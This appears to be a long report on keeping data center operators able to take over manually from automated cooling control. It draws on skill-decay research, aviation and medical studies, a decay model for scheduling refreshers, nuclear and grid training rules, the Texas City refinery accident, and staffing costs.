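Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, collected studies that tested people right after training and again after an interval without practice. They expressed each loss as

*d* = (later mean score − mean score after training) / standard deviation

A *d* of −1 means that the average person has fallen to a level that about 84% of freshly trained people would beat. The 178 results they analyzed break down as follows:

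| Time without practice | Results | Average *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | 3 | 0.02 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| Over a year | 3 | −1.27 |

Each row of the table comes from different people doing different tasks, so the losses don't grow steadily. More than half of the results cover a week or less. The table is good evidence that people lose a lot when they stop practicing, but nobody could use it to predict how a crew will perform in the ninth month.

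Arthur and colleagues give a *d* of −1.4 for the loss after a year without practice, which means that about 92% of freshly trained people would outperform the average person who had gone that long without practising. They misleadingly describe this as the average person performing at less than 92% of their earlier level, which makes the loss sound much smaller.

Performance on cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions, fell by an average of 1.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.75 for physical tasks. Performance scored on accuracy fell by 1.00, while the drop was only 0.32 for performance scored on speed. A takeover depends mainly on diagnosing the fault and choosing the right response, so it belongs with the cognitive and accuracy-scored tasks, which declined more. These averages combine all the intervals without practice, so some of the difference could come from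 when researchers tested each kind of task.

People also lost far more skill when they were later tested under different conditions from those they trained in, 2.07 standard deviations against 0.94. The larger figure is based on only four results, but the difference is another reason to make a simulator's screens match the control room's.

Corey Tatel and Phillip Ackerman used much more data in *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which covers 1,344 results from 457 reports. They estimated that people lose 0.08 standard deviations a month on measures of accuracy, and 0.06 on measures of speed or a mixture of the two. People lost half of what they had gained in training after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 11 months for mixed measures and 13 months for speed.

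Their review covers only skills that involve movement, so it applies better to closing a breaker than to working out why a chiller has stopped. In *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, the dissertation behind the review, Tatel (2023) applied the same restriction to studies published before 1999 and found that accuracy fell by only 0.13 standard deviations in the first week, whereas Arthur and colleagues had found a loss of 1.01. The older analysis had included tasks that depend more on factual knowledge, which may explain much of the gap.

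Two of Tatel's other findings are encouraging for data centers. Accuracy declined more slowly on real-world tasks than on laboratory ones, and more slowly when people had occasional chances to use the skill. Routine maintenance gives operators some of those chances. But only 29 of the 493 intervals in Tatel's data were longer than six months, so the estimates for a year or more are much less certain.

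The two analyses differ on whether skill at fixed procedures fades faster than skill at continuous control. Arthur and colleagues found smaller losses for fixed procedures, but suspected this was because more of their continuous tasks were cognitive. Tatel found that skill at continuous tasks held up better on mixed measures, but found no clear difference on accuracy. A site therefore has no good reason to practise the generator start-up sequence and neglect steadying a temperature by hand, or the reverse.

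### Hand control and thinking in the cockpit

Steve Casner's team at NASA, which also ran the experiment on familiar and unfamiliar emergencies, studied how years of automation had affected airline pilots. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 16 pilots flew routine and nonroutine scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator while the researchers removed the automation in steps. Inside Science describes the steps. With the autopilot off, the pilots flew by hand but still followed the computer's instructions. With the flight director off too, they had to work out those instructions from their instruments. Finally, they had to keep track in their heads of where they were and where they were going.

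According to Flight Safety Foundation, researchers recorded how often pilots strayed significantly from the correct speed, altitude or course. Werfelman (2015) reports in *Use It or Lose It* that the pilots' hand control and instrument scanning remained strong, even among those who said they seldom practiced. Their thinking skills had weakened, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of that position was "flat-out intellectual work".

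The researchers tested the pilots only once, so the study doesn't show how fast either skill fades, and some pilots may never have been good at navigating without a map. The sample of sixteen pilots was also small. Still, the result is consistent with the larger losses that Arthur and colleagues found for cognitive tasks.

Similar evidence comes from medicine, where the skill is one of judgment. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite a study of colonoscopy at several hospitals. After doctors began using AI to help spot precancerous growths, they found such growths in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so Gan and Gan caution that changes in effort or in the mix of patients could also explain the fall.

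In a data center, the equivalent of hand control is raising a pump's speed in small steps, opening a valve or closing a breaker as two generators come into phase. Keeping track of position corresponds to knowing where the heat is going, which chillers are running or locked out, how much heat each can remove, which readings to trust and how many minutes are left before the equipment overheats. The BMS overview screen does much of this tracking for the operator, as a map display does for a pilot.

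An instructor can test a trainee's reasoning separately by hiding the overview and leaving only the individual readings. In the invented plant from the earlier takeover exercise, suppose one chiller is removing 2.5 MW of a 3 MW load, and the supply water is at 22°C with a limit of 24°C. The trainee should work out that the loop is warming by 0.12 K a minute and will reach its limit in about 17 minutes. An operator who can adjust the pump speed smoothly but can't make this estimate may spend those minutes on the wrong repair.

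Operators handle most of a cooling takeover through a screen, so the skills that Casner found to last well make up a smaller part of their job than of a pilot's.

### What kind of refresher

Annette Kluge and Barbara Frank, psychologists who study how operators of automated plants retain skills, did the laboratory work closest to running a cooling plant. In two experiments with 68 people each, they taught participants a start-up procedure on a simulated process plant and compared four kinds of refresher.

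In the first experiment, one group practiced the procedure again and another had to show they could still do it. Both refreshers helped people retain the skill, but the demonstration took more mental effort. In the second, one group rehearsed the steps mentally and another took a knowledge test on the procedure. Both helped people retain their knowledge of it.

This suggests different uses for each. A ten-minute quiz or mental walk-through takes little effort and can remind operators which valve opens first, but they need to practise the full procedure to stay able to do it. A demonstration also shows the site who can no longer do it.

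Kluge and Frank's participants learned one procedure in a laboratory, and the experiments lasted only weeks. A start-up procedure is also easier to rehearse than a diagnosis. In later experiments with 240 people, the two psychologists distinguished tasks with a fixed sequence, tasks in which the next step depends on conditions, and tasks with sequences that run in parallel. Starting a generator by hand is mostly a fixed sequence. When an operator is finding out why the water is warming, the next step depends on each reading, and doing this while holding the pump speed steady means following two sequences at once. If a site refreshes only the written start-up procedure, its operators won't practise the other two kinds of task.

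There is less research in working plants. *What should I do now?* (2025) describes two studies of short refreshers in the chemical industry. In one, 24 trainee technicians practiced emergencies in virtual reality, and they made fewer errors and responded faster. In the other, 45 people had three game-like teamwork sessions at their workplace and used the skills more afterwards. Repeated assessments can improve scores by themselves, so the refreshers may not account for all of the improvement.

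Ruhr University Bochum (2022) describes a wider review of complex cognitive skills, which concluded that even minor refreshers help. Good feedback during the original training also improved retention, as did software that directs learners' eyes to the relevant reading. Experienced and motivated people kept their skills longer, so a site may need to give its newest operators refreshers more often than its experienced ones.

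### The longest safe interval

A simple model can turn a rate of decay into a training schedule. Let *P*(*t*) be the chance that an operator handles an unannounced takeover correctly *t* months after last practicing. If the skill fades quickly at first and then more slowly,

*P*(*t*) = *P*min + (*P*0 − *P*min)·e^(−*t*/*τ*)

where *P*0 is the chance right after practice, *P*min is the level to which it eventually falls, and *τ* is the time constant, which is larger for skills that last longer. If the site requires the chance to stay at or above *P*req, setting *P*(*t*) equal to *P*req and solving for *t* gives the longest interval between sessions:

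*t*max = *τ*·ln[(*P*0 − *P*min) / (*P*req − *P*min)]

Suppose *P*0 is 0.95, *P*min is 0.35, *P*req is 0.75 and *τ* is 12 months. Then *t*max is 12·ln(0.60/0.40), or about 4.9 months. All four inputs are assumptions chosen for illustration, not measurements from data center operators. The interval is proportional to *τ*, so an error in *τ* carries straight through to the schedule:

| *τ* (months) | Longest interval if *P*req is 0.75 | Longest interval if *P*req is 0.85 |
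|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 months | 0.5 months |
| 6 | 2.4 months | 1.1 months |
| 12 | 4.9 months | 2.2 months |
| 24 | 9.7 months | 4.4 months |
| 36 | 14.6 months | 6.6 months |

Tatel and Ackerman's figures give a rough idea of a realistic *τ*. In this model, half of the gain from training is lost after 0.69*τ*. If that takes 6.5 months, as it did for accuracy, *τ* is about 9.4 months and the longest interval, with the other numbers above, is 3.8 months. If it takes 13 months, as it did for speed, the longest interval is 7.6 months. An annual refresher would be too rare in both cases.

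The shape of the curve is also an assumption. Tatel tried curved functions but kept a straight line, because the curves either fitted no better or implied that skill sometimes improved without practice. The line for accuracy starts with a loss of about a quarter of a standard deviation soon after training, then falls steadily. It gives an interval of roughly 3.3 months instead of 3.8, so the choice of curve matters less here than the choice of *τ*. Over several years it would matter a great deal, because a straight line eventually predicts that people do worse than if they had never been trained.

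How often operators need to practise depends on the skill level required as well as the rate of decay. A takeover can need two separate skills, such as diagnosing the fault and then steadying the plant. If the operator's chance of success at each has fallen to 75%, and failures are independent, the whole takeover succeeds only 56% of the time. Raising that to 75% requires about 87% on each skill, which shortens the practice interval from 4.9 months to 1.8. If diagnosis also fades faster than hand control, operators should practise it more often instead of practising every skill once a year.

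A site can estimate its own *τ*, but only if it tests people before refreshing their training. Many organizations test after the refresher, which shows that the refresher worked but not how well people would have coped the day before. Suppose crews succeed in 95% of exercises right after training, and 14 out of 20 crews succeed when they face a new fault without warning six months later. If *P*min is 0.35, *τ* is about 11 months.

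Twenty crews are too few for much confidence in that number. The true success rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%, which puts *τ* between three and a half months and four years. Pooling results from several sites would help, as would scoring each exercise in more detail than pass or fail. Until it has better data, a site could start with an exercise every two or three months and lengthen the interval only if crews still do well on the test before each refresher.

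Retraining only after trouble starts is too late, because skills keep fading until the new training takes effect. Gan and Gan give an example in which people lose 10% of their capability each period and new training first helps four periods after a failure begins. To have enough capability throughout, the organization must start with 1.37 times what it needs. If a vendor withdrew a data center's faulty optimizer for several weeks, operators would have to supervise simpler controls that few of them remember well. Their skill on the first day would depend entirely on earlier practice.

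### Operators who never ran the plant by hand

The decay model applies only to people who have already learned the skill. Casner's pilots had learned to fly by hand before they spent years supervising automation, but someone hired into a new automated data center may never have steadied a water temperature or brought a generator online by hand. Bainbridge worried about this next generation of operators. A short refresher would teach them very little.

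Operators also need refreshers more often if their initial training is poor. If the first course brings an operator only to 0.80 instead of 0.95, the longest interval between refreshers in the model falls from 4.9 months to 1.4, with everything else unchanged. The site would then need more than eight refreshers a year to keep the operator just above the required level, and would do better to extend the first course.

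Part of that extra time should go to practice beyond the first success, which Arthur and colleagues call overlearning. If a trainee needs ten attempts to perform a task without error, five more attempts are 50% overlearning. Earlier reviewers had considered it the most important influence on retention. Arthur and colleagues found only a weak effect, but few of their studies reported the amount of overlearning and the amounts varied little, so their analysis is a poor test of its influence. For a takeover, the extra attempts should use different faults, because in the experiments on unexpected failures, repeating a predictable drill prepared people badly for a new failure.

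New operators also need some practice without the AI's help, because assistance can hide a learner's mistakes. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Proximal State Nudging* about driving aids that blend the learner's steering with an expert controller's. With such an aid, the learner may not know whose steering produced a clean lap. They built an aid that guides learners toward situations where they have the most to gain, such as recovering after drifting wide in a corner, and gives them less help there.

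In a test with 60 people learning to race or parallel park in a simulator, the new aid produced up to seven times as much improvement in unassisted driving as ordinary blending, with half as many collisions as practicing alone. The exact figures are uncertain because the participants were divided between two tasks, and driving demands much faster reactions than running a cooling plant. Still, the experiment shows that people can learn while software helps them, provided the help is designed for learning.

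A data center could apply the same idea in its training simulator. New operators would first run the plant by hand, then under BMS rules, and would use the optimizer only after showing that they could manage without it. Later, the optimizer could withhold its recommendations more often in the conditions where each trainee made the most mistakes.

### Manual running on the live plant

Operators can also keep their skills up through scheduled practice on the real plant, which was Bainbridge's first remedy. Aviation offers some support for this. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying predicted performance on a manual approach better than total experience did. The pilots who had flown more recently may have differed in other ways, but the result fits the evidence on skill decay.

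A data center can schedule such practice at two levels, on BMS rules or by hand. The table compares both with a simulator refresher:

| | Simulator refresher | Live plant on BMS rules | Live plant by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| What operators practice | Finding faults, deciding and recovering | Leaving AI control and following the plant under simpler rules | Moving pumps and valves, and steadying the plant |
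| What is missing | Anything the model leaves out | Serious failures and hand control | Serious failures |
| Main cost | Staff time, and keeping the model up to date | Some extra energy | Extra staff to supervise |
| Main risk | Learning the model's errors | A bad transition between controllers | Causing an outage |

The middle option adds little to the energy bill. If the cooling equipment in the invented 3 MW plant draws 600 kW and the optimizer saves a tenth of that, four hours without it use an extra 240 kWh, which costs about $24 at 10 cents per kWh. The session also tests whether the plant can leave AI control properly, which a simulator can't confirm. A monthly session seems easy to justify if the plant has spare cooling at the time.

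Hand operation is harder to justify because the practice can cause the outage it is meant to prevent. Suppose ten operators each do four sessions a year, and one session in 1,000 causes an outage. Practice would then cause an outage every 25 years on average. Suppose also that the site needs a manual takeover once every ten years, and practice raises the chance of success from 55% to 85%. Practice would then prevent only one outage every 33 years, so the site would be better off without it. If only one session in 5,000 caused an outage, practice would cause one every 125 years and would be well worth doing. These rates are invented, and a site would have to estimate its own from its record of mistakes during maintenance.

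To reduce the risk of hand operation, the site can schedule it for when the weather is cool and the computing load is light, start with colder water than usual, keep a spare chiller running and let the trainee control only one loop at a time. A second operator should watch the temperature and return the loop to automatic control if it reaches a limit agreed in advance. Nobody should be working on the backup equipment that day.

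These precautions also make the session less like a real takeover. The trainee feels how slowly the water responds and how a real valve sticks, but everything is working and there is plenty of time. Live practice is therefore best for hand control and for checking the equipment, while most practice in diagnosis has to happen on the simulator. Skill in diagnosis probably fades faster than skill in hand control, so a site that can offer only one kind of practice should usually choose the simulator, as long as somebody keeps its model accurate.

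Good automation will make it tempting to cut back on practice. Gan and Gan modeled an organization that balances the cost of practice against the errors missed by both its staff and an automated checker. With the weakest checker, the organization kept all its routine practice, and its staff caught 75% of errors when the checker first failed. With the best checker, it kept no routine practice, and its staff caught 21.5%. These results come from a simulation with chosen parameters. The organization cut practice because the benefit on ordinary days no longer justified the cost. A manager who reviews the training budget after a quiet year would face the same calculation, so it is safer to set a minimum amount of practice in advance.

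The site then has to record whether the practice happens. Gan and Gan recount that the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines in 2013 to include more manual flying in normal operations. Three years later, a government auditor found that the agency could not determine how often pilots flew manually. A data center's control software can log every period of manual operation, but it should record who was at the controls as well as for how long. Otherwise the most experienced operator may take every session while colleagues watch, and the site's total will look adequate even though most of the team has not operated the equipment manually all year.

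## What nuclear plants and power grids require

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses both US nuclear plants and their operators. Federal law requires the people at a reactor's controls to hold personal licenses, and they must pass regular tests, usually on a simulator, to keep them, so the amount of practice isn't left to a manager's judgment. The NRC's system is the obvious model for a data center that is serious about takeover training, although parts of it would be expensive to copy.

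### A license for one control room

A candidate for a license takes a written examination and an operating test. According to FindLaw's *§ 10.55.45 Operating tests*, the operating test has two parts, a walkthrough of the plant and a test on a simulator or, with NRC approval, on the plant itself. Preparation takes a long time. Union of Concerned Scientists' *Commendable Effort* describes a class of 20 workers at the Vogtle plant in Georgia who began preparing nearly two years before the 2011 examinations for supervisors, which ten of them took.

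Candidates who fail can reapply after two months, or after six months if they fail a second time. The employer must also describe the extra training and certify that the candidate is ready, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the federal rule, *§ 55.35*.

A nuclear plant operator's license covers a single facility and expires after six years. *Subpart F—Licenses*, in the online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), also requires each operator to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under a licensed colleague, including a full tour of the plant, before working alone again.

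### A simulator that has to keep matching the plant

Most of the rules concern a plant-referenced simulator, which copies one plant's control room, including its consoles, and lets crews use that plant's procedures. eCFR's *§ 55.46 Simulation facilities* requires the simulator to respond as the real plant should to the operator's actions and to normal, transient and accident conditions. The owner must test its performance for as long as it is in use, keep each result for four years or until a newer one replaces it, and correct any discrepancies. The NRC is entitled to see any test failure that is still uncorrected at the time of an examination or inspection.

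If license candidates use the simulator to gain experience at the controls, its physics model must also match the reactor's most recent fuel load. Fresh fuel changes how a reactor responds, much as filling a data hall with new racks changes how fast the coolant warms.

NRC rules used to require owners to run a quarter of their simulator performance tests each year on a four-year schedule. The schedule fitted badly with newer simulators, whose makers tested them by running whole training scenarios, so NRC staff dropped it. The final rule (NRC, 2001) also ended the routine reports on uncorrected failures and let candidates count simulator work toward their required experience.

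Inspectors now compare the owner's testing with ANSI/ANS-3.5, the industry standard for nuclear training simulators. They also watch the simulator during a real examination and sample both open and closed discrepancies, according to the NRC's *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance* (2024), the procedure they have followed since January 2025.

The owners of the new AP1000 reactors at Vogtle and at V.C. Summer in South Carolina had to ask for special approval to hold operating tests, because their simulators did not yet meet the NRC requirements for plant-referenced simulators. A new data center would face the same difficulty, since its operators need to train before the data center is finished and the simulator can be checked against it.

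### Requalification every two years

Operators train throughout their careers in consecutive cycles of up to 24 months. The plant's owner runs the training program and tests its own crews, and the NRC approves and inspects the program. Every operator takes an operating test each year and a written examination each cycle.

The regulation lists 27 maneuvers and failures, 12 to be practiced every year and 15 every two years. The annual list includes losses of electrical power and of coolant flow. The two-year list includes instrument failures and "malfunction of an automatic control system that affects reactivity", which is close to the takeovers data center operators might face. An owner can replace the list with a program based on a systematic analysis of the job, if the NRC approves it.

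Crews typically go through the same training in successive weeks. In the annual test, each operator performs at least five individual tasks and takes part in at least two simulator scenarios. At least 40% of the tasks must be "alternate path" tasks, in which the usual method doesn't work and the operator has to use another. Each scenario should contain at least five malfunctions, including one after the crew has begun its emergency procedures.

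Crews tested later could learn the answers from those tested earlier, so fewer than half of the scenario events are allowed to repeat from one week to the next. During the week, owners also keep people who have finished a test item away from those who haven't. These precautions make the drills less predictable, but the crew still knows that it will face an emergency that day.

### After a failed examination

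An operator or crew that fails gets remedial training and then a new test. NRC inspectors check that the new test is as demanding as the first and that every scenario event has changed enough to require different actions, so memorizing the right responses to the first scenario should not be enough to pass. The older regulation lets the NRC require proof of the extra training before an operator returns to duty. For reactors licensed under newer rules, eCFR's *§ 53.780 Training, examination, and proficiency program* is stricter and requires the owner to take the operator off licensed duties until he or she passes a retake.

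NRC inspectors also record a performance deficiency if more than 20% of the individuals or crews at a plant fail. This threshold is coarse for crews, because a plant with six crews stays below it if one fails (17%) and exceeds it if two fail (33%). A failure rate of 50% or more can prompt an inspection of the whole training program, and the NRC can give the examinations itself if it no longer trusts the owner to do so.

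### Reactors that don't depend on their operators

The newer rules also create a separate class of plant that must meet its safety criteria without human action. eCFR's *§ 53.800 Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* requires that no credible human error can disable the safety features these plants rely on. The NRC affirmed the rules in March 2026 as a voluntary alternative way to license commercial reactors (Campbell, 2026, *Navigating Nuclear*).

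Generally licensed reactor operators must still practice on the plant or a simulator, and the owner must take anyone who fails a requalification examination off duty until they pass a retake. eCFR's *§ 53.815 Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* lets the owner propose how often to examine them, while owners of other reactors licensed under the new rules must examine operators at least every 24 months.

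A data center could apply the same distinction to individual failures. If standby pumps and throttling protect the chips when coolant stops, operators don't need an annual test on how they respond in those few seconds. The site does need evidence that the protection works whatever an operator does, which is a stricter requirement than having the equipment installed.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed a broad revision of its licensing and oversight rules, but none of the 17 provisions summarized in Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) concerns operator training.

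### How much licensed crews differ

Crews still differ after all this training. The best-known evidence comes from the International HRA Empirical Study, whose results appeared from 2009 onward. Human reliability analysis (HRA) estimates how likely people are to fail at a task. Researchers compared these estimates with the performance of 14 licensed crews at the Halden simulator in Norway.

In one scenario, a tube broke inside a steam generator, and radioactive water from the reactor leaked into the steam system. The crews had to work out which steam generator was leaking and isolate it. In a straightforward version, they took about 10 to 21 minutes, and one crew missed the researchers' 20-minute limit. In a harder version, a steam pipe broke first and the radiation readings that usually reveal a broken tube were missing. Crews took about 20 to 45 minutes, and seven missed a 25-minute limit.

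The missing readings explain much of the delay. The procedures used those readings to direct crews to the right instructions. Without them, crews had to infer the leak from other signs, such as an unexpected rise in the steam generator's water level. Some did this early, while others first worked through more of the written steps. Crews also differed in how quickly they followed the procedures and how their leaders organized the discussion.

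A second comparison, even more relevant to data centers, involved a pressure relief valve that stuck partly open after the crew had tried to close it. Each crew had five minutes to shut a backup valve. All seven crews whose position indicator correctly showed the relief valve as open did so in time, while none of the seven whose indicator showed it as closed did. If the indicator had made no difference, this split would occur by chance about once in 3,400 tries. Both sets of crews were licensed and trained, but one had a false reading like the one that misled the optimizer in the earlier takeover exercise.

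Some of the variation may have arisen because the crews used Halden's computer displays instead of their own control rooms. A later US study avoided this by using a plant's own training simulator, but only four crews took part. Four crews can reveal a weakness in a procedure, but they are too few to estimate reliably how often crews fail. If crews fail half the time, all four will still succeed in one test out of 16.

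### What made the good crews good

The quicker Halden crews show that licensed operators can diagnose a confusing failure under pressure. It is unclear whether simulator training is the reason, because every licensed crew trains on a simulator and there is no untrained crew to compare them with.

Selection might also explain why nuclear operators perform well. Only half of the Vogtle class took the examinations, and people who get through two years of preparation might do well with less simulator time. Nuclear crews also have detailed emergency procedures, years of experience and automatic protection that gives them time to think. Comparing the industry's record before and after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident doesn't separate these causes, because plants improved their training, procedures and control rooms at the same time.

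A narrower problem with the annual test is that crews take it on the same simulator they practice on. A pass shows that they can handle the simulated plant, but whether they can handle the real one depends on how well their skills transfer, as discussed earlier.

Plants could use the two-year list to get better evidence without leaving anyone untrained. At any moment, some crews practiced a given failure last month and others 20 months ago. If plants tested all of them on that failure without notice and compared the results with the time since practice, they could measure how much the training helps and how fast its effect fades. The evidence would be more convincing if several plants pooled their results and assigned the practice dates at random.

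### Emergency training on the power grid

Grid operators have a lighter rule, PER-005-2, which covers the training of operations staff. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States. FERC approved PER-005-2 in *North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Order Approving Reliability Standard* (2014). The standard took effect in July 2016, under the timetable in NERC's *PER-005-2 — Operations Personnel Training*.

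Bose, Podmore and Spanel quote a requirement that certain grid organizations must give their system operators emergency training with a simulator, virtual technology or other technology that replicates how the grid behaves. It applies to organizations in charge of facilities where exceeding a limit could make a large part of the grid unstable, and to those that use protection systems or operating guides to keep within such limits. The requirement leaves the choice of technology open, so a company can meet it without a replica of its own control room.

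One objection to using simulation for all staff, in the comments collected by NERC (2014), was that some transmission owners only carry out instructions from others and don't see the wider grid or decide what to do in an emergency. Data centers divide work in a similar way, so the person who decides which valve to open needs the simulator, and the technician who opens it when the control room asks needs practice with the valve itself.

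### The refinery that did without

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. Operators restarting a unit had overfilled a distillation tower. Liquid flowed in for three hours while none came out, and nobody recognized what was happening.

The US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) concluded that inadequate operator training contributed to the accident. The operator at the control board had taken a two-day general troubleshooting course and computer tutorials and had learned the rest on the job. BP had not taught him the dangers of overfilling a tower or the importance of calculating a material balance, which compares what enters a unit with what leaves it. Comparing a cooling plant's calculated load with its power meters is the same kind of check.

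The refinery had several chances to add simulator practice. A review in 2001 called for either a simulator or regular "gun drills", in which a shift talks through a hazardous situation. Refinery records listed the drill program as complete, but audits in 2003 and 2004 found no sign of it. In February 2003, after an incident in another unit, investigators recommended that the refinery consider simulator training for all board operators. The training department had been asking for simulators since 2000. Its head later wrote that the obstacle had always been the initial cost and the people and money needed to keep simulators current.

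Between 1998 and 2004, the department's budget fell by half and its staff fell from 28 to eight. The unit's training coordinator spent about 5% of his time on training because he was standing in for supervisors, scheduling staff and working on other projects.

A simulator might not have prevented the explosion. The board operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 straight days, and the CSB investigators thought fatigue had probably impaired his judgment. Their evidence that simulators had improved operators' knowledge at two other BP plants came from reports of success, not a controlled comparison. The history is better evidence of how a training plan can fail. BP's plan had no protected staff or budget, and someone could mark an action as complete without running a drill.

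### What data centers have to do

I know of no law, industry standard, insurer or customer contract that requires data center operators to train on a simulator. The NRC's rules cover reactors, and PER-005-2 covers organizations that run the grid, so neither applies to data center companies. IT Brew's *Data centers face shortage of professionals with experience* describes companies that arrange training, such as in-house courses and partnerships with colleges and equipment vendors, because they can't hire enough skilled people.

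Uptime Institute's assessments of how well a data center is run cover staff training, and US workplace rules require electrical safety training for workers who face a risk of shock. As far as I know, neither requires simulator practice in taking over from automatic control.

The answer is least certain for contracts and insurance policies, which companies rarely publish. A bank could require yearly failure exercises from its data center provider, or an insurer could lower the premium of a provider that runs them, without anyone outside knowing. For a firm answer, a company would need to read its own contracts and policies and the full text of the main data center standards, such as EN 50600 and TIA-942.

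### How the conditions compare

| | Nuclear control room | Data center |
|---|---|---|
| License | Personal, and valid for one facility | None comparable |
| Procedures | Emergency procedures that operators review on a schedule | The company's own, which vary in detail |
| Time for training | Crews take turns in training weeks | Whatever is left after covering the shifts |
| Plant life | Over 40 years at most US reactors | Often decades for the building, a few years for the computers |
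| Equipment change | Slow, with new fuel at regular intervals | Fast, since each generation of racks can need different cooling |
| Worst outcome | Release of radioactive material | Lost service and damaged equipment, rarely injuries |

The bottom row is the strongest reason for the difference in rules. A government has good reason to require training when a failure could hurt neighbors. When a company and its customers bear most of the losses, they can usually decide how much training to pay for. But an outage at a site that serves hospitals or banks also affects people who have no contract with the company.

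### What the hours cost

The time available for training depends mostly on how many people a site employs. A small data center with two operators on duty around the clock needs 17,520 hours of work a year. If each employee is paid for 2,080 hours, of which perhaps 240 go on leave and sickness, a team of ten can work 18,400 hours. That leaves 880 hours for training.

A nuclear plant might have six crews, each of which spends one week in six in training. Plants vary, and crews spend only part of a training week on the simulator.

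| | Hours per person per year | Share of paid hours |
|---|---|---|
| Data center, all the time left after covering shifts | 88 | 4% |
| Data center, six four-hour simulator sessions | 24 | 1% |
| Nuclear crew, all training | 347 | 17% |

The six sessions would meet the earlier suggestion of an exercise every two months. They fit into the 88 hours available, but safety courses, vendor training and meetings have to share that time. One resignation would cut the team's capacity to 16,560 hours, less than it needs to cover the shifts. Training would then stop or depend on overtime, much as the coordinator at Texas City ended up doing other people's jobs.

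If the data center's operators spent the same share of their time training as nuclear operators do, each would have only 1,493 hours a year for shifts, and the site would need 12 operators instead of ten. At $100,000 each, the two extra operators would cost $200,000 a year. The training alone would cover that cost only if it prevented a $1 million outage every five years, and the site may not have one that often.

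A larger company can share relief operators among its buildings. The manager interviewed by IT Brew was responsible for seven buildings and about 150 people. If each building had ten shift operators, giving all 70 of them six sessions a year would take 1,680 hours, less than one full-time employee works in a year. Relief operators who know several of the buildings could cover those hours. A nuclear plant can't borrow operators this way because an operator's license is valid only at their own facility.

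### Whether to copy the nuclear model

The best argument for copying it is financial, since a serious outage can cost more than $1 million. Large companies also build many halls to the same design, so one simulator can serve them all. Suppose a simulator costs $1 million to build, lasts five years and takes $200,000 a year to keep accurate. That comes to $400,000 a year, which is a lot for one site but only $20,000 each for 20 identical ones.

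Rapid hardware changes weaken that argument less than they seem to. If new racks force the company to rebuild the simulator every two years, the cost rises to $700,000 a year, or $35,000 for each of the 20 sites. For a company with a single site, the same change could easily make a simulator too expensive. Sites that share a design can also become less alike over time, so the shared model would need separate settings for each site, and someone at each site would have to check them.

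The shortage of senior staff is a harder problem to solve. More than half of data center operators have trouble finding qualified candidates, and 28% had staff hired away by competitors last year, according to Uptime Institute figures reported by IT Brew. A good instructor has to know how real failures develop, so a training program would compete with the sites for the same experienced people. Wes Cummins, chief executive of the data center company Applied Digital, told IT Brew that "there's no training for experience." Simulators are meant partly to supply some of that experience. An expert who records how a past failure developed can help train crews at 20 sites, but doing so takes the expert away from a working plant before any crew benefits.

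Failover, or moving the computing to another site, can remove much of the reason to train for a takeover. If a service can run elsewhere within a minute, losing one hall does little harm and the operators can let it shut down safely. This works if the service's owners designed it for failover and the second site has room. It doesn't help a customer whose machines are all in one building, and there may be no other site that can run a large AI training job.

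I think most data centers should skip the license, the replica control room and the sixth crew, and copy the rules that cost little. A company can list the simulator's known errors with a name and date beside each, set a minimum number of hours at the controls for every operator, and keep later crews from learning the scenario in advance. Until a crew that fails passes a retest that requires different actions, it can keep supervising the automation with an experienced operator on call to lead any manual takeover.
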